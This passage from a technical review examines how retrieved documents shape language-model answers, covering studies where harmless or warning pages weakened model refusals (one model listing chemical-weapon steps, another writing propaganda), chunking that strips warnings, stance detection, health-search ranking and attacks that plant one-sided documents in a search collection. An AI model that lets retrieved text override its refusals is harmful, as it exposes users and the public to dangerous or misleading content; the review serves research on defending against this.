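In that study, the search engine chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the search step and chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, then tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 of these questions.

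Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no document, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. The last two conditions usually included three articles each. Another model judged that the articles chosen for their answers fully answered 200 of the questions and partly answered the other 146, and that the other articles on the same topic answered none. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

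All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the article containing the answer and least often when they had random articles. Compared with no documents, on-topic articles clearly increased the rate of harmful answers for Qwen and slightly increased it for Phi, whose rate stayed very low. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the rate was about the same or lower.

A second measure is the share of answers that contained the specific harmful information requested, whether or not the judges flagged those answers.

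| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen's figure barely rose with on-topic articles, although the judges found clearly more harm, so the additional harmful answers probably contained dangerous material other than the expected answer. Without documents, Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon. Given on-topic articles, it noted that they lacked the answer but then supplied a list of steps. With random articles, it only noted that they lacked the answer.

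The low rates with random articles are limited evidence of safety. The prompt told the models to use only the documents provided, and many refused because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous. The same instruction probably also lowered the on-topic rates relative to the rates without documents, where the prompt told models to use their own knowledge. Comparing on-topic with random articles avoids this problem because the prompts were the same, and on-topic articles increased harm in all five models.

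### Which earlier claims hold up

Harmless documents can make some models less safe, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser confirmed this clearly for only one model out of five. Their Llama model did not become less safe with on-topic articles, whereas Llama-3-8B became much less safe with "safe" passages in the earlier study by An and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of Llama and selected documents differently. Some passages that An and colleagues labeled safe may have contained part of an answer, and the newer study's check was designed to exclude such passages.

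The newer study also left out requests to write harmful content, such as propaganda, so it didn't test cases like the climate speech, where a document can be useful to the model without containing an answer.

An and colleagues concluded that the model safest without documents would probably also be the safest with them. Phi and Llama fit this pattern, but Qwen was third safest without documents and the least safe when given either the answer article or on-topic articles. Developers therefore can't rely on a test without documents to predict how a model will behave in a RAG system.

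The earlier study also found more unsafe answers as the number of passages grew. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the loss of safety is largely independent of what a system retrieves. On one of the paper's harm tests, a small Gemma model refused 88% of requests without retrieval and between 57% and 63% with access to Wikipedia or the web. The results with random articles are strong evidence against this interpretation.

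Those results don't show whether document length also matters. In an example from Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the on-topic articles are about 34,000 characters long and the random ones about 8,000. The article with the answer has about 9,000, so content made a large difference between documents of similar length.

### Pages that argue against the request

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) focused on sources that warn readers, unlike the two studies above. It paired 1,405 real web pages with 320 harmful requests, and a model rated each page by how far it opposed or enabled the request. The pages in the most opposed group included safety warnings, counterarguments and fact-checks.

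Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters fetched a page and used its content to respond to the request. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page given to the model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Opposed to the request | 2.25 |
| Neutral | 2.71 |
| Directly enabling the request | 2.91 |
| Opposed, but about an unrelated subject | 1.70 |

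Pages that opposed the request thus made the responses more harmful than no page did. The 25% increase reported in the paper is in the average score, on a scale that starts at 1, not in the number of harmful responses. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Among commercial models, it was 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these four is a current frontier model.

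In one case, much like Alexa's misuse of Full Fact, Llama 3.1 8B used a fact-check to support the Russian propaganda accusation it rejected, which concerned the war in eastern Ukraine. The model refused to write a text supporting the accusation without the page. When given the page, it wrote an encyclopedia-style passage that presented the accusation as fact and cited sources that the page did not contain.

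Nawal and colleagues argue that such a page leads the model to use information it already has about the subject. They compared harmful responses from two Qwen models with the page and with what the same model wrote when its tendency to refuse was switched off. Most responses shared more words with the unrestricted version than with the page, though they compared only 25.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite cautionary pages, keeping the warnings but replacing the words for the harmful subject with neutral placeholders. The table shows the estimated probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals.

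| Page given to the model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Cautionary page | 18% | 30% |
| Same page with the subject masked | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

The page's subject therefore seems to matter more than its length or the act of fetching it. However, the measure is rough because a response can open with "Based on the page" and still refuse. The sample is also unclear because the paper describes using 50 requests per model for which the page had increased harm, drawn from a pool of 100, but elsewhere lists only 26 and 28 such requests in those pools.

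Filtering the pages would not solve the problem. Llama Guard 3, which classified each page by its content alone, flagged 19% of the opposed pages and only 39% of the directly enabling ones. Filtering the responses worked much better, cutting the share that scored 3 or more from 46.4% to 5.1%, but it had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.

### The missing experiment: removing only the warning

None of these studies removed a warning from a document and measured the effect. Nawal and colleagues came closest, but their opposed and enabling pages were separate documents that also differed in length, source and detail. When they masked the subject, they kept the warning, and they did not test the reverse.

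Researchers could start with several hundred pages in which a heading, verdict or "do not" applies to a particular passage. They would give each model the same request with several versions of each page.

| Version of the page | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Intact | Shows how the model responds when it has the warning |
| Warning removed | Shows what changes without it |
| Neutral text of the same length removed | Shows whether any cut of that size has the same effect |
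| No page | Shows what the model does on its own |

The main comparison would be between the two shortened versions. Suppose that, out of 600 pages, 84 led to a harmful answer without the warning and 63 did so without the neutral text. The warning would then have prevented harm on a net 21 pages, or 3.5%. To judge whether this could be chance, the researchers would look at the pages where the two versions gave different results. If 45 pages led to harmful answers only without the warning and 24 only without the neutral text, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

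A test should also pair each page with more than one kind of request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) compares a harmful request with a plain request to summarize the same page, which shows how much the result depends on the request. Adding an innocent question would cover the situation behind the seizure snippet. For the invented page about cast iron, the question would be "how do I clean a cast-iron pan", tested on versions of the page with and without the heading that begins "Never do this".

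The judge's input should include the request and the answer but not the page. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that adding harmless documents to a safety judge's input changed its verdict on about 8% of answers. In a sample of 150 changed verdicts checked by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong. For innocent questions, people would also have to check whether the answer recommends what the page warned against, since a general safety judge may not flag advice to put a pan in the dishwasher.

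If Nawal and colleagues are right that a page's subject is what weakens refusals, removing the warning should make little difference to harmful requests, but it could matter a great deal for innocent questions. Someone who asks how to clean a pan has no particular wish to use the dishwasher, and the heading may be the only sign that using it is a mistake. Keeping warnings attached to passages would then prevent many reversals but do little against harmful requests.

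## Extraction methods that keep a passage's context

Someone who asks how to clean a cast-iron pan should get the warning "Never do this to a cast-iron pan" along with the five items listed below it. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep context with a passage, but most were designed to fix unclear pronouns or failed searches rather than lost warnings. None of the studies below counted how many warnings survived, so any judgment about that rests mainly on how each method works.

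### Attaching titles and headings

The simplest method keeps track of the headings as it splits a page and writes the page's title and the headings above each chunk at the top of that chunk. Chunk B of the pan page would begin with "Never do this to a cast-iron pan". If a cut came after the third item, the chunk with items four and five would get the same heading. The method that Gupta and colleagues patented for Google collects the same headings but uses them only for scoring.

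The program first has to recognize the heading, and it may miss one that is only bold text. A later step can also lose the context by copying a single item out of the chunk.

Some evidence suggests that headings matter. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked people to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they made sense alone. In pilot tests, the page title proved crucial and section headings were often necessary. But a later search experiment included the title with every passage, so its results don't show how much the title helped.

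### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense without its context and keeps its meaning. By the definition of Choi and colleagues, a rewrite has to meet two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret it without any context.
2. On its own, it is true under the same conditions as the original sentence was in its context.

"Clean the cast-iron pan in the dishwasher" already meets the first condition. It fails the second if advice counts as a claim about what people should do, because the page advises against the dishwasher. "Never clean a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher" meets both.

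The definition therefore requires keeping the "never", but the models are trained on examples that cover narrower skills. The table shows how often each kind of edit occurred in a sample of 200.

| Edit | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | 40.5% |
| Narrow a noun | Add "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" to "all fights" | 13% |
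| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | 11.5% |
| Add optional background | Introduce Charles Darwin as a naturalist | 10% |
| Add a phrase that applies to the whole sentence | Add "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" | 7% |
| Remove a linking word or phrase | Delete "For instance" | 3.5% |

None of these edits restores a negation, and removing a word like "however" could hide a contrast. Wikipedia also contains few commands, and the researchers left out single-sentence paragraphs, which may have excluded many list items.

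Two of the researchers judged 100 rewrites by their best model, a version of Google's T5, and found 67.5% sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, compared with 78.5% of rewrites by people. The model mostly erred by changing too little, and a missing "never" would be an error of this kind. About 69% of the words it added matched human rewrites, but it added only 31% of the words that people had added.

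In a test with 150 questions, raters preferred the human-rewritten sentence to the original by 730 votes to 426, and to the whole paragraph by 850 to 456, not counting ties. They chose the better presentation of an answer, and nobody tested whether the answers misled them.

The definition also leaves out anything a source only implies. If somebody asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the reply implies "no", but a valid rewrite doesn't have to preserve that. A list headed "What my roommate does to cast iron" might clearly be a list of mistakes, but a rewrite could truthfully report that the roommate puts the pan in the dishwasher without conveying that this is a mistake.

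*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) describes a later method that uses a language model without special training. The model splits the sentence and its context into discourse units, marks the unclear units in the sentence, finds units in the context that clarify them, and then rewrites the sentence. With GPT-4o, the method scored 0.499 on SARI, which compares a program's edits with human ones. A plain prompt scored 0.373 and the trained T5 model scored 0.522. In a separate test on questions that require several facts, using the rewritten evidence raised the answer score by 1.58 points.

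This method would probably miss the pan's heading because the step that marks unclear units uses only the sentence itself, and "Clean the cast-iron pan in the dishwasher" contains nothing unclear. A prompt in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) has a similar weakness. It requires a claim to mean the same alone as in context, but then has the model leave the claim unchanged if a reader without the context would have no questions. A claim can be clear enough to raise no questions even when removing the context has reversed its meaning.

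### Adding a note to each chunk

In 2024 Anthropic proposed giving a language model a whole document and one chunk of it at a time, and having the model write a short note on each chunk's context. The retrieval program puts the note in front of the chunk before computing the chunk's embedding. It can also include the note in an index for exact-word searches.

Anthropic measured how often a search failed to put the relevant material among the top 20 chunks. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, lists the percentage improvement from each step. The table converts these percentages into the number of failures that remain for every 100 original failures.

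| System | Failures left |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chunks | 100 |
| Notes added before embedding | 65 |
| Notes also used in exact-word search | 51 |
| Re-ranker added | 33 |

The notes can't take all the credit for the last row, since a re-ranker would probably help without them too.

A good note for chunk B would be "These are five things never to do to a cast-iron pan." But the model could also write "This part of a page on cast iron covers cleaning and storing a pan." Either note would help a search find the list, so both could count as successes under Anthropic's measure, although only the first would protect the reader. The problem in the pan example was the missing heading, since the search had already found the list.

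Developers could tell the model to include in its note any negation, condition or attribution that applies to the chunk. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, a prompt change that included a similar instruction about negations reduced omissions. Developers would also have to give the note to the model that writes the answer, because using it only for searching wouldn't put the warning in the answer.

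### Encoding the whole document before splitting it

Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, reverse the usual order of splitting a document and computing embeddings. In late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole document first and produces a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, which can reflect text anywhere in the document. The program then splits the document and averages the vectors within each chunk. If a chunk runs from token *a* to token *b*, its embedding is

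(v<sub>a</sub> + … + v<sub>b</sub>) / (b − a + 1).

In one example, a sentence from a Wikipedia article refers to Berlin only as "the city." The similarity between the sentence's embedding and that of the word "Berlin" was 0.75 with ordinary chunking and 0.85 with late chunking.

Late chunking raised the average search score from about 52 to 54 out of 100 across three embedding models and four collections of documents. The score, nDCG, is higher when relevant documents are closer to the top. Late chunking did not help when the relevant fact was buried in unrelated text, which only added noise. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) goes further by training embedding models to use the context of the whole document.

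With late chunking, the embedding of the pan list could partly reflect the word "never". But the chunk's text stays the same, so the language model would still receive five instructions without the warning. The method could even do harm by linking the list more strongly to cast iron, making a search more likely to return it without its heading.

Günther and colleagues also compared late chunking with Anthropic's notes, using one invented financial report. The two methods gave the relevant chunk nearly equal similarity scores, 0.852 and 0.859, compared with 0.634 for ordinary chunking. Late chunking takes less compute because it doesn't need a language model to write notes, but it can't add a missing "never" to the text, as a note can.

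### Selecting discourse units together with the units they need

Discourse-aware extraction controls which pieces of a document a program may copy. Xu, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Extractive Text Summarization*, built a system called DiscoBERT that works in four steps:

1. One program cuts the document into discourse units.
2. A parser joins the units into a tree and marks which part of each join is central (the nucleus) and which is supplementary (the satellite).
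3. A set of rules turns the tree into a list of dependencies. A supplementary unit depends on the central one. If both are central, the second depends on the first only if it has no grammatical subject of its own.
4. A language model scores the units. The program selects the highest-scoring ones and adds every unit they depend on, directly or through other units.

One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a prize-winning photograph of a boy being carried to an Ebola treatment center. If the program selects the unit about medical staff carrying him, it must also include the unit that names the boy and the one that introduces the photograph.

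DiscoBERT matched human summaries slightly better than a similar system that copied whole sentences. Its ROUGE-2 score, based on shared word pairs, was 20.9 against 19.9 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 30.4 against 29.0 on New York Times articles. Human raters, however, scored DiscoBERT lower overall than a whole-sentence system, at 3.24 out of 5 against 3.45. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a discourse-based extractor with similar rules also produced many misleading summaries.

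The rules do little to preserve warnings because they usually make a warning depend on the claim it qualifies, so the claim can still be copied without the warning. In the earlier sentence about feta, DiscoBERT can't copy the condition about pasteurized milk alone, but it can copy "Feta is safe during pregnancy" without the condition. To protect readers, the rules would also have to make a claim depend on its conditions, its attribution and any statement that contradicts it. Summaries would get longer, and the parser would have to identify these relations reliably.

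### Headings and lists in a discourse parser

The photograph sentence starts with the label "Winner:", which the parser treats as supplementary. DiscoBERT can therefore select the description of the photograph without the label, as it does in the paper's example. Losing "Winner:" is harmless, but a warning such as "Never do this to a cast-iron pan" could be dropped in the same way, because it is also a short label in front of the text it governs.

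Deng and colleagues describe a common test for deciding which of two units is central. If one unit can be deleted and the other is still about as easy to understand, the deleted unit is supplementary. In the pan list, "Store it with the lid on" is still easy to understand without its heading, but its meaning is reversed. A parser that judges only how well the remaining text reads would mark the heading as supplementary, and the result for the list depends on that decision.

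| How the parser treats the heading | What the program copies if it selects item five |
|---|---|
| Central, with the items depending on it | The heading and item five, possibly with other items |
| Supplementary, like "Winner:" | All five items without the heading |
| Not part of the text it receives | All five items without the heading |

The program would copy all five items in the last two cases because commands have no grammatical subject. If the parser marked the items as equally central, each would depend on the one before it. Selecting the last item would then bring in the other four, so the rule meant to prevent fragments would produce a complete, fluent list of bad advice.

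Parsers are also trained on few such pages. The standard training and test collection, the RST Discourse Treebank, consists of Wall Street Journal articles, which rarely contain lists of instructions. Xu, Gan and colleagues traced most of DiscoBERT's errors to the parser and to their own rules for dependencies. In one example, the police say that a man thought to have drowned is fine. If the program copied only "actually he is fine", the reader would not learn who he was or who had said so.

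### Discourse structure in RAG

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the retrieved text and adds a description of its structure. A language model first builds a discourse tree for each chunk of 256 tokens. After a search returns ten chunks, the model labels the relations between them, such as contrast or condition, and writes a plan for the answer. The model that writes the answer receives the chunks, trees, relations and plan.

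In the paper's example, one chunk reports 12% fewer flu cases with vitamin D, and another reports no significant effect overall. The first result applies only to certain people, such as adults with a vitamin D deficiency in winter. An ordinary RAG system might miss this condition and conclude that vitamin D prevents flu, but one that recognizes it can limit the claim to those people.

The researchers tested the method on Loong, a set of questions about long collections of documents. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo rated their quality out of 100.

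| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.3 |
| Ordinary RAG with linking words such as "however" between chunks | 50.4 |
| Ordinary RAG with a general plan | 51.4 |
| Disco-RAG | 62.1 |
| Disco-RAG without the plan | 59.8 |
| Disco-RAG without relations between chunks | 57.1 |
| Disco-RAG without discourse trees | 56.2 |

The trees thus added about six points, but they had to be reasonably accurate. Randomly changing some of the labels for central and supplementary units lowered the score to 55.2, slightly below the score without any trees. Even on newspaper text, the parser scored only 63.1 out of 100 for these labels, compared with 70.4 for a specially trained parser. *RAG-RST* (2026) tries to improve such parsers by retrieving examples for them to follow.

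These scores measure general answer quality, but a small human evaluation comes closer to measuring lost context. Three graduate students rated the faithfulness of summaries of 15 scientific articles on a three-point scale, giving Disco-RAG 2.53, ordinary RAG 1.67 and human summaries 2.88. A higher rating could reflect fewer invented facts, fewer missing caveats, or both.

The pan page would fit into one 256-token chunk, so the parser would process the heading and the list together. On a longer page, they could end up in different chunks. Liu and colleagues parse each chunk separately, so the tree for the list wouldn't include the heading. The later step could still connect the two chunks, but only if the search had returned both. The method's extra steps also make it slower than ordinary RAG and require more computing power.

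### Trimming retrieved text to save cost

Other researchers try to shorten what the language model receives, because much of a retrieved passage is irrelevant to the question and can distract the model. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Araki and colleagues, 2023) describes FILCO, a model trained to reduce a retrieved passage to its most useful sentence. Prompts became 44% to 64% shorter, and answers improved. On a set of real search questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 4.3 or 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

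To create training examples, the researchers scored each sentence in one of three ways: whether it contained the correct answer, how many words it shared with the answer or the question, or how much it raised the probability that a model would give the correct answer. The last score is a ratio:

probability of the answer given the question and the sentence / probability of the answer given the question alone.

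In an invented example, the correct answer is that the pan should not go in the dishwasher, and a model gives it a probability of 0.10 from the question alone. No single sentence raises that probability much, but the heading and the first item together do.

| Text added to the question | Probability of the correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Heading | 0.12 | 1.2 |
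| Heading and first item | 0.60 | 6 |

FILCO's training procedure scores sentences separately and keeps only the best one, so it would never score the combination. Here it would keep the heading, which is harmless but doesn't answer the question. Scoring by shared words would favor the item about cleaning the pan in the dishwasher, which on its own reverses the page's advice. Wang and colleagues warn that when a question contains a false claim, choosing text that resembles it may reinforce the error.

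Trimming conflicts with methods that add context because it tends to keep the sentence that contains the answer and cut the heading or verdict that governs it. Rewriting the items before trimming can reduce this conflict. If a program first puts the warning into each item, as in "Never clean a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher", trimming to one sentence can't remove the negation.

The extra words don't have to add much computation. Choi and colleagues estimated the computation needed to process a passage as the square of the combined length of the passage, the question and one separator. With a 10-word question, a 25-word sentence takes 36², or 1,296 units, and a 100-word passage takes 111², or 12,321. Adding "never" to the sentence raises its total to 37², or 1,369 units, which is less than 6% more. In their search experiment, rewritten sentences performed nearly as well as 100-word passages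 with about a tenth of the computation.

### Giving the model the whole page

Many current models could read the whole page, though tests with older models suggest that more text doesn't always lead to better answers. Liu and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B all the documents for each Loong question instead of selected chunks. It scored 59.5 on the shortest collections, compared with 62.8 for ordinary RAG, and 32.2 on the longest, compared with 35.6. But the model dates from 2024 and the longest collections ran to between 200,000 and 250,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle one web page.

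For the pan question, giving the model the whole page is probably the best simple remedy. The model would receive the heading, the list and the correct advice at the end, and the developer wouldn't have to predict which sentences mattered.

A warning could still get lost in other ways. The search may leave out the page that contains it, and converting pages to plain text can erase crossed-out lines like those in the risotto article. The model can also omit a limit that was in the text it received, as the studies of clinical notes and research abstracts found.

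### Dimming words instead of removing them

Glassman and colleagues suggest keeping the whole document and changing how it looks. Their example is Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation, a reading tool that Gu developed. It uses AI to judge which words matter most and makes the others fainter but legible. Someone in a hurry can read mainly the darker words and look at the rest when something seems odd.

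The argument for dimming is that it lets readers see the context a summary might omit. To check a summary for omissions, they would have to read the source as well, which defeats the purpose of a summary. A second AI system could look for omissions, but readers would then have to check its judgments too.

Glassman and colleagues report that people using the tool read documents faster and understood them just as well. That is encouraging, but a skimming reader could understand a document in general and still miss a single "not". If the tool dimmed the first two words of "Do not hold the person down", the darker words would form a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The warning would still be on the screen, though, so a reader who looked again could catch the mistake.

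Dimming suits people who have a document open and want to skim it. It doesn't suit a voice assistant, and it would make a search results page much longer. A search engine could use it on a smaller scale by showing the whole section around an answer, with the heading undimmed and the less relevant sentences in gray.

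## Detecting whether a source endorses or rejects a claim

Keeping "That is a lie" next to a quoted recipe helps only if the system detects that the writer rejects the recipe. Researchers call this task stance detection. A program receives a text and a target, which is a claim or an action, and labels the text's position on the target. For extracted answers, the useful labels are "endorses", "rejects", "warns against" and "merely reports".

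Most research uses coarser labels. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists support, opposition and neutrality. It also distinguishes stance from tone, since "The policy is harsh but necessary" sounds negative but supports the policy.

The label depends on the target, so a single document can take several stances. Scocca's article in Slate takes all four. Google once extracted a cooking time from it that he had called a lie.

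| Text the program receives | Target | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted recipe alone | Onions caramelize in about 5 minutes. | Endorses |
| The whole article | Onions caramelize in about 5 minutes. | Rejects |
| The whole article | Onions need 45 or 50 minutes over a moderate flame. | Endorses |
| The whole article | Cook finely chopped onions over the highest heat. | Warns against |
| The whole article | Butter speeds up caramelizing. | Merely reports |

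The label in the first row is correct for the recipe but not for Scocca, who was only quoting it. Scocca quotes the claim about butter from an editor's email without confirming or denying it.

Before showing an answer, a search engine could check whether the source endorses or rejects it. If the source rejects it, the search engine could choose another passage or show the claim with the writer's verdict.

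### Scoring health searches by what pages recommend

Much of the early work on stance in search concerned medical questions. From 2019 to 2022, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search systems on shared collections, had a track on health misinformation. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) describes the third year. Teams searched more than a billion web pages for answers to 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organizers had used a credible source to determine the correct answer to each question, and the answer to the ice question was no.

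Assessors judged how useful and credible a page was and whether it supported the treatment, without consulting the official answer. The organizers then combined these judgments and the official answer into a single value.

| Page about ice on burns | Value |
|---|---|
| Very useful, warns against ice, excellent source | 12 |
| Very useful, warns against ice, source with low credibility | 8 |
| Very useful, takes no position on ice, excellent source | 6 |
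| Not useful | 0 |
| Recommends ice, source with low credibility | −1 |
| Recommends ice, excellent source | −3 |

A wrong page from a trusted source gets the lowest value because people are more likely to believe it. A page that warns against ice can get the highest value, so a system gains nothing by hiding every page that mentions a bad treatment.

The organizers scored each search system by how closely its ranking resembled an ideal ranking of the helpful pages, minus how closely it resembled a ranking that put the most harmful pages first. A basic keyword search scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, so its results were slightly closer to the harmful ranking.

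### How Vera reorders pages

Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Vera*, found that rankers trained on standard collections can promote harmful pages. Those collections contain mostly credible pages, so a ranker learns to judge relevance but gets little practice at telling good advice from bad. Their system, Vera, adds a stance label. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, explain how it works:

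1. A keyword search fetches 1,000 pages.
2. MonoT5, a cross-encoder, scores each page's relevance to the question.
3. Vera, a language model trained on judgments from the 2019 track, processes the question with a relevant excerpt from the page. It estimates the probability *t* that the excerpt's answer is yes and the probability *f* that it is no. The remaining probability goes to a label for weak evidence.
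4. The program combines relevance and stance into a final score.

If the correct answer is yes, the score is

λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (*t* − *f*).

If the correct answer is no, *f* − *t* replaces *t* − *f*. The number λ, which sets how much relevance counts, is 0.5 in this invented example.

| Page | Relevance | *t* | *f* | Score if the correct answer is no | Score if the program assumes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
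| Recommends ice | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Warns against ice | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The formula ranks the warning above a page that matches the question better when it is given the correct answer, but it ranks the harmful page far ahead when it is given the wrong one.

Vera was the best system in the 2020 track, scoring 68% higher than the second-best entry. In 2021 its two best entries scored about 0.298 for helpful pages and 0.040 for harmful ones. They also beat a ranking by people who had searched for correct pages but had not sorted them by credibility. But the Vera team used the official answers and rewrote the questions by hand to match them, which a public search engine can't do for every query.

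### Predicting the correct answer

In the final year, the organizers withheld the answers and asked teams to predict them. Pradeep and Lin tried two methods on the 50 questions. One gave GPT-3 eight worked examples and had it answer without any web pages, and it got 86% right. The other averaged Vera's labels for the 50 most relevant pages and took the more common answer, and it got 68% right. Combining the two raised accuracy to 88%. In later tests, GPT-4 reached 94%, which matched the best entry with human help.

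A language model also used the predicted answer to rewrite the question as a statement, for example that an ankle brace does not help a certain injury. MonoT5 then ranked pages by their relevance to that statement.

| Ranking method | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| MonoT5 with the original question | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MonoT5 with a statement based on GPT-3's answer | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
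| Vera with GPT-3's answer | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Vera with GPT-4's answer | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Vera with the official answer | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

MonoT5 on its own raised the scores for both helpful and harmful pages. Most of the improvement over it came from rewriting the question, and Vera's stance labels added a little more.

The results also depend heavily on the predicted answer. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) lists several entries from the Vera team marked "neg". These seem to use GPT-3's answers in reverse, because the matching predictions were right exactly 14% of the time, while the original answers were right 86% of the time. A version of Vera that ranked by stance alone scored 0.292 for helpful pages and 0.097 for harmful ones with the original answers, but 0.109 and 0.279 with the reversed answers.

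Preventing a reversal is easier in one respect than Vera's task of finding pages that give correct advice, because it doesn't require determining whether the advice is correct. To avoid attributing to Scocca the claim that onions caramelize in five minutes, a system only has to detect that he rejects it.

### When most sources agree on the wrong answer

Google said in 2022 that a language model called MUM could recognize when several high-quality sources agreed on a fact, even if they used different words. Google uses MUM to check the "callout", the few words in large type above a featured snippet, against other pages. In Google's example, the callout gives the time sunlight takes to reach Earth as 8⅓ minutes. Google reported that the check had meaningfully improved callouts but gave no figure.

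As described, the check doesn't cover the rest of the snippet, and it compares facts without checking whether a page endorses or rejects them. It also fails when most sources share an error, as the onion recipes may have done.

Taking the majority answer from several independent sources magnifies their tendency to be right or wrong. If five such sources are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Five pages that copy the same recipe are no more reliable than one.

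The 2022 track shows this happening with real pages. Averaging Vera's labels gave the right answer to 21 of the 25 questions where the correct answer was yes, but to only 13 of the 25 where it was no. The pages probably favored treatments that don't work, though Vera may also have mislabeled some pages.

One possible remedy is to rely on credible sources, and Google limits its comparison to those it considers high quality. Another is to use a language model's own knowledge, as Pradeep and Lin did with GPT-3. This works best for settled questions that came up often in the model's training data. It works less well for new findings, which are a main reason people search the web.

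### Conflicting pages in a chatbot's prompt

A chatbot that answers from several pages can receive advice and a warning against it in the same prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single page can influence a model, using questions and pages from the 2020 and 2021 tracks. The table shows how often GPT-5's answer matched the official one.

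| Page given to GPT-5 | General health (27 questions) | COVID-19 (22 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Written by a language model to support the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

GPT-5 gave up many correct answers after receiving one harmful page. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that it resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better because developers had paid more attention to that subject in training. In further tests, GPT-4.1 kept much of its accuracy when it received a helpful page along with a harmful one, and the order of the two pages made little difference.

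The harmful pages in this experiment themselves recommended the wrong thing, so it measures reliance on bad sources rather than the effect of losing a source's framing. But it also shows that if a search step discards a refutation and passes on only the false claim, a model may repeat that claim even if it would have answered correctly on its own.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use stance labels to choose which documents a model receives. They studied 210 questions on controversial issues, where an attacker could add true but one-sided documents to the collection being searched. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, searching further down the results if a category has too few. The researchers also instruct the model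 to weigh the best evidence on both sides.

In the strongest attack, planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the collection's argumentative documents on each topic. Another model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Protection | Planted documents in favor | Planted documents against |
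|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from balancing the documents, because an instruction can't supply arguments missing from the prompt. The average could still be near zero if individual answers were one-sided in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

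This quota would be a bad idea for first aid. If someone asked whether to hold down a person having a seizure, a search engine using the quota would look as far as the fiftieth result for two pages in favor. Yang and colleagues limit their method to questions without a single accepted answer, so the search engine would first have to identify those questions.

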